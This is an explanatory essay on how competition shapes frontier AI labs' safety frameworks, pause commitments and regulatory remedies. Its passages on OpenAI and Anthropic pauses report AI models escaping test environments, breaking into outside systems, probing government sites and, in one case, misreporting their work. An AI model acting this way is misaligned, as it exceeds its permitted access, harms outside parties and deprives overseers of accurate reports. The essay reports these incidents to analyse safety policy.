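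OpenAI's reason for weakening safeguards when a rival's model lacks them is that safeguards on one model achieve less if people can get the same help elsewhere. This is true, but the argument becomes dangerous when many companies use it. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add only half a percentage point. OpenAI might consider that increase too small to matter. But if five companies, including OpenAI, reasoned this way and each added half a point, the chance would rise to 7.5%.

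A company's promise to remain more protective than its least careful rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but it lets that rival set the minimum. If the rival blocked 60% of dangerous requests, a company that had been blocking 99% could drop to 61%, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change.

Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it, but OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, criticizes OpenAI for being vague about how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting the special clause's conditions, because its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models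 whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider the capabilities and safeguards of similar public models as one factor in its ordinary release decisions. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models have few safeguards. Google does not have to announce that it is relying on this argument or promise to be more protective than its rivals.

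Google also wrote that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant companies provided similar protection. Its wording has become firmer in one respect, because it dropped an earlier warning that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what others did. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement overall but objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. This is a particular problem when a company has to judge its competitors' safeguards, because a low opinion of them makes its own release easier to justify.

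| Developer | What it may do if a rival has weak safeguards | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Lower its own safeguards against the same danger | It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Google (April 2026) | Count its own release as adding less risk | It must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Continue development without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | It must still publish its own safety goals, which are not binding, and regular reports on the risks |

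### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than either of these. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the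 strongest security measures might be impossible without help from governments.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no such promise if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when competition puts the most pressure on it. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

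The old promise had also become much more expensive to keep. Anthropic earned little in 2023 but took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer that stopped releasing new models would lose more than four fifths of its share within a year. A company protecting its revenue would have dropped the promise, but so would one that sincerely believed a pause would help less careful developers. Anthropic's safety argument would be more convincing if the company took a clear lead and then gave up substantial sales by delaying its next release. It may seldom have that chance, since its typical frontier release in the OpenRouter data came a week after a rival's.

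In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic can reply that its example influenced others while the policy was in force, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. But now that Anthropic has weakened its policy, its example could lead other companies to weaken theirs.

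On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

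Anthropic had the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings that summer, but the ratings only compare it with its competitors, and even the most careful company in a dangerous race could be unsafe. The main disagreement is over whether a careful company makes the race safer by taking part. Anthropic's argument that it does holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it and doesn't cause the others to go faster. Models of racing suggest that the second condition is hard to meet, because another strong competitor usually increases the pressure on everyone else.

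### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice paused work on its most advanced models without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

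In the next incident, on 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

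OpenAI lost time but probably little immediate revenue from its September pause. The pause covered only internal work, and ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI could therefore keep earning the roughly $109 million a day it was making that quarter. It would lose revenue only if the pause delayed later models. If the next model would have added $20 million a day, for example, an 11-day delay would have cost $220 million, or about 2% of the quarter's revenue. OpenAI gave up a more immediate source of income that month when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

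The company also had commercial reasons to pause, because another escape could have led to lawsuits or driven away business customers. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August measures. He thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's behaviour would determine how long it lasted.

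Still, these pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI accepted a delay anyway, while both companies were preparing to go public. But a two-week pause costs far less than the open-ended one Anthropic had once promised, so it does not show that a company would keep such a promise for a year.

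That summer, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, 北京商报 reports. Those engineers could otherwise have been building products to sell, but the newspaper does not report how long the reassignment lasted.

### Remedies and the release decision

Governments can change several of the factors that determine whether a company releases a risky AI system, such as the benefit of releasing it and the compensation the company would owe after a failure.

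| Remedy | What it changes for the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | It pays more of the harm it causes | It cannot pay more than its assets |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays for risks beyond its assets, through the premium | Insurers may be unable to judge the risk |
| Fines | It can lose money before any harm occurs | A poor company may be unable to pay |
| Restrictions on market access | It loses the benefit of releasing in that market | It can still release elsewhere |
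| Common testing rules | Its rivals must wait too, so it loses less by waiting | Some rivals may be exempt or abroad |
| Agreements between developers | Its rivals promise to wait too | The companies may break antitrust law, or use the agreement to protect revenue |

Unlike the fear of lost revenue, liability need not weaken as a reason for caution when a rival releases first. A company that would owe 500 for a failure would still owe 500 if a competitor had a similar product. But liability does little to restrain a firm with too few assets to pay the damages, such as the earlier start-up that would accept a 67% chance of causing 500 in harm.

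If the start-up had to insure itself for the full 500, and the insurer could judge the risk accurately, it would release only if the chance of failure was below about 2%. If the insurer instead could not tell a safe system from a dangerous one and charged everyone a premium of 5, the start-up would accept a failure chance of up to 50%, because it gains 10 if the product works. Insurers have no record of accidents with advanced AI comparable to their record of car accidents, and they could not pay for a large enough catastrophe.

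The European Union can act before anyone suffers harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (2026). The maximum fine is about $12 billion for a company of Alphabet's size and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, or three quarters of what it takes in each year.

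That start-up might not have €15 million, so the power to keep its model off the market, and away from customers, could restrain it more than the fine. But if Europe accounts for only a fifth of the expected benefit, a ban there would leave the start-up with most of its reason to release the model elsewhere. The law may also not cover incidents that occur during testing, because some lawyers think these fall under a research exemption, The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (2026).

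Requiring every developer to pass the same tests addresses competition more directly, because a company that spends a month on them need not fear that a rival will skip them and take its customers. In a policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. An established company may also favour such rules out of self-interest, because it can spread the cost of testing over far more revenue than a start-up can.

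Lawmakers can reduce the burden of safety rules by exempting smaller companies, but these may have the least to lose. California's law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Anthropic also recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which is some evidence that it does not want regulation mainly to keep them out of the market. A threshold based on what a model can do would protect the public better than one based on revenue, since a small company can release a dangerous model. National rules would still not bind foreign rivals, and they look unlikely in the United States for now. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

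### Agreements to slow down

Without such rules, developers could agree among themselves to wait. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation on slowing development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described their new position as putting safety over growth, "even at a cost". On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down would reduce what customers get for their money. According to Huamani, the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

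The danger the subscribers describe is real even if the executives are sincere. An agreement to pause for safety would protect revenue much as the cartel in Zhang and colleagues' model does, because no developer would lose sales to another's new release. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a long pause was protecting the public or the companies' revenue.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by the AI policy researcher Felstead, explains why an agreement between AI companies to pause development could be illegal in the US. US courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its justification. Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might reject safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost could owe three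 times the damages they caused.

The legal risk depends on how the agreement works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a solution. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it faces little legal risk but cannot count on the others to pause. A binding contract is more reliable but also more likely to be illegal. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold up another's product.

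AP reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A waiver could leave less room for collusion if it covered only pauses that follow a failed test and an independent body decided when work could resume. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would be cleaner, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring.

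### Competition policy and the demand for reliability

Competition policy can discourage caution. For example, Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive distribution contracts makes it easier for rivals to reach Google's users, which gives Google a reason to release an AI product sooner. Users benefit from the earlier release if the product is safe, but the ban also weakens one of Google's reasons to hold back an unsafe product.

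An incumbent's tendency to delay releases to protect revenue is not a good argument for protecting monopolies, because those delays depend on whether a product threatens sales rather than whether it is dangerous. Delays can also deprive customers of useful products. Governments can instead encourage new companies to enter the market while requiring every company to pass the same tests for the same dangers. These policies still conflict where testing is expensive, but a public testing body or subsidised tests could reduce the cost for small companies.

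Competition can also make AI safer, because customers want products that work. A bank choosing between several AI agents has reason to avoid one that deletes records or misreports its work, and a developer that fears losing the bank has reason to fix those faults. OpenAI's cancelled release fits this argument, since tests showed that the model misreported its work. Anthropic's success in selling to businesses while it had the best safety rating also fits, though customers may simply have preferred its models for programming.

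Customers mainly reward safety they can see and benefit from. A hospital would soon stop using an assistant that got doses wrong. It would have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station, and it might prefer a competitor's model that refuses fewer requests.
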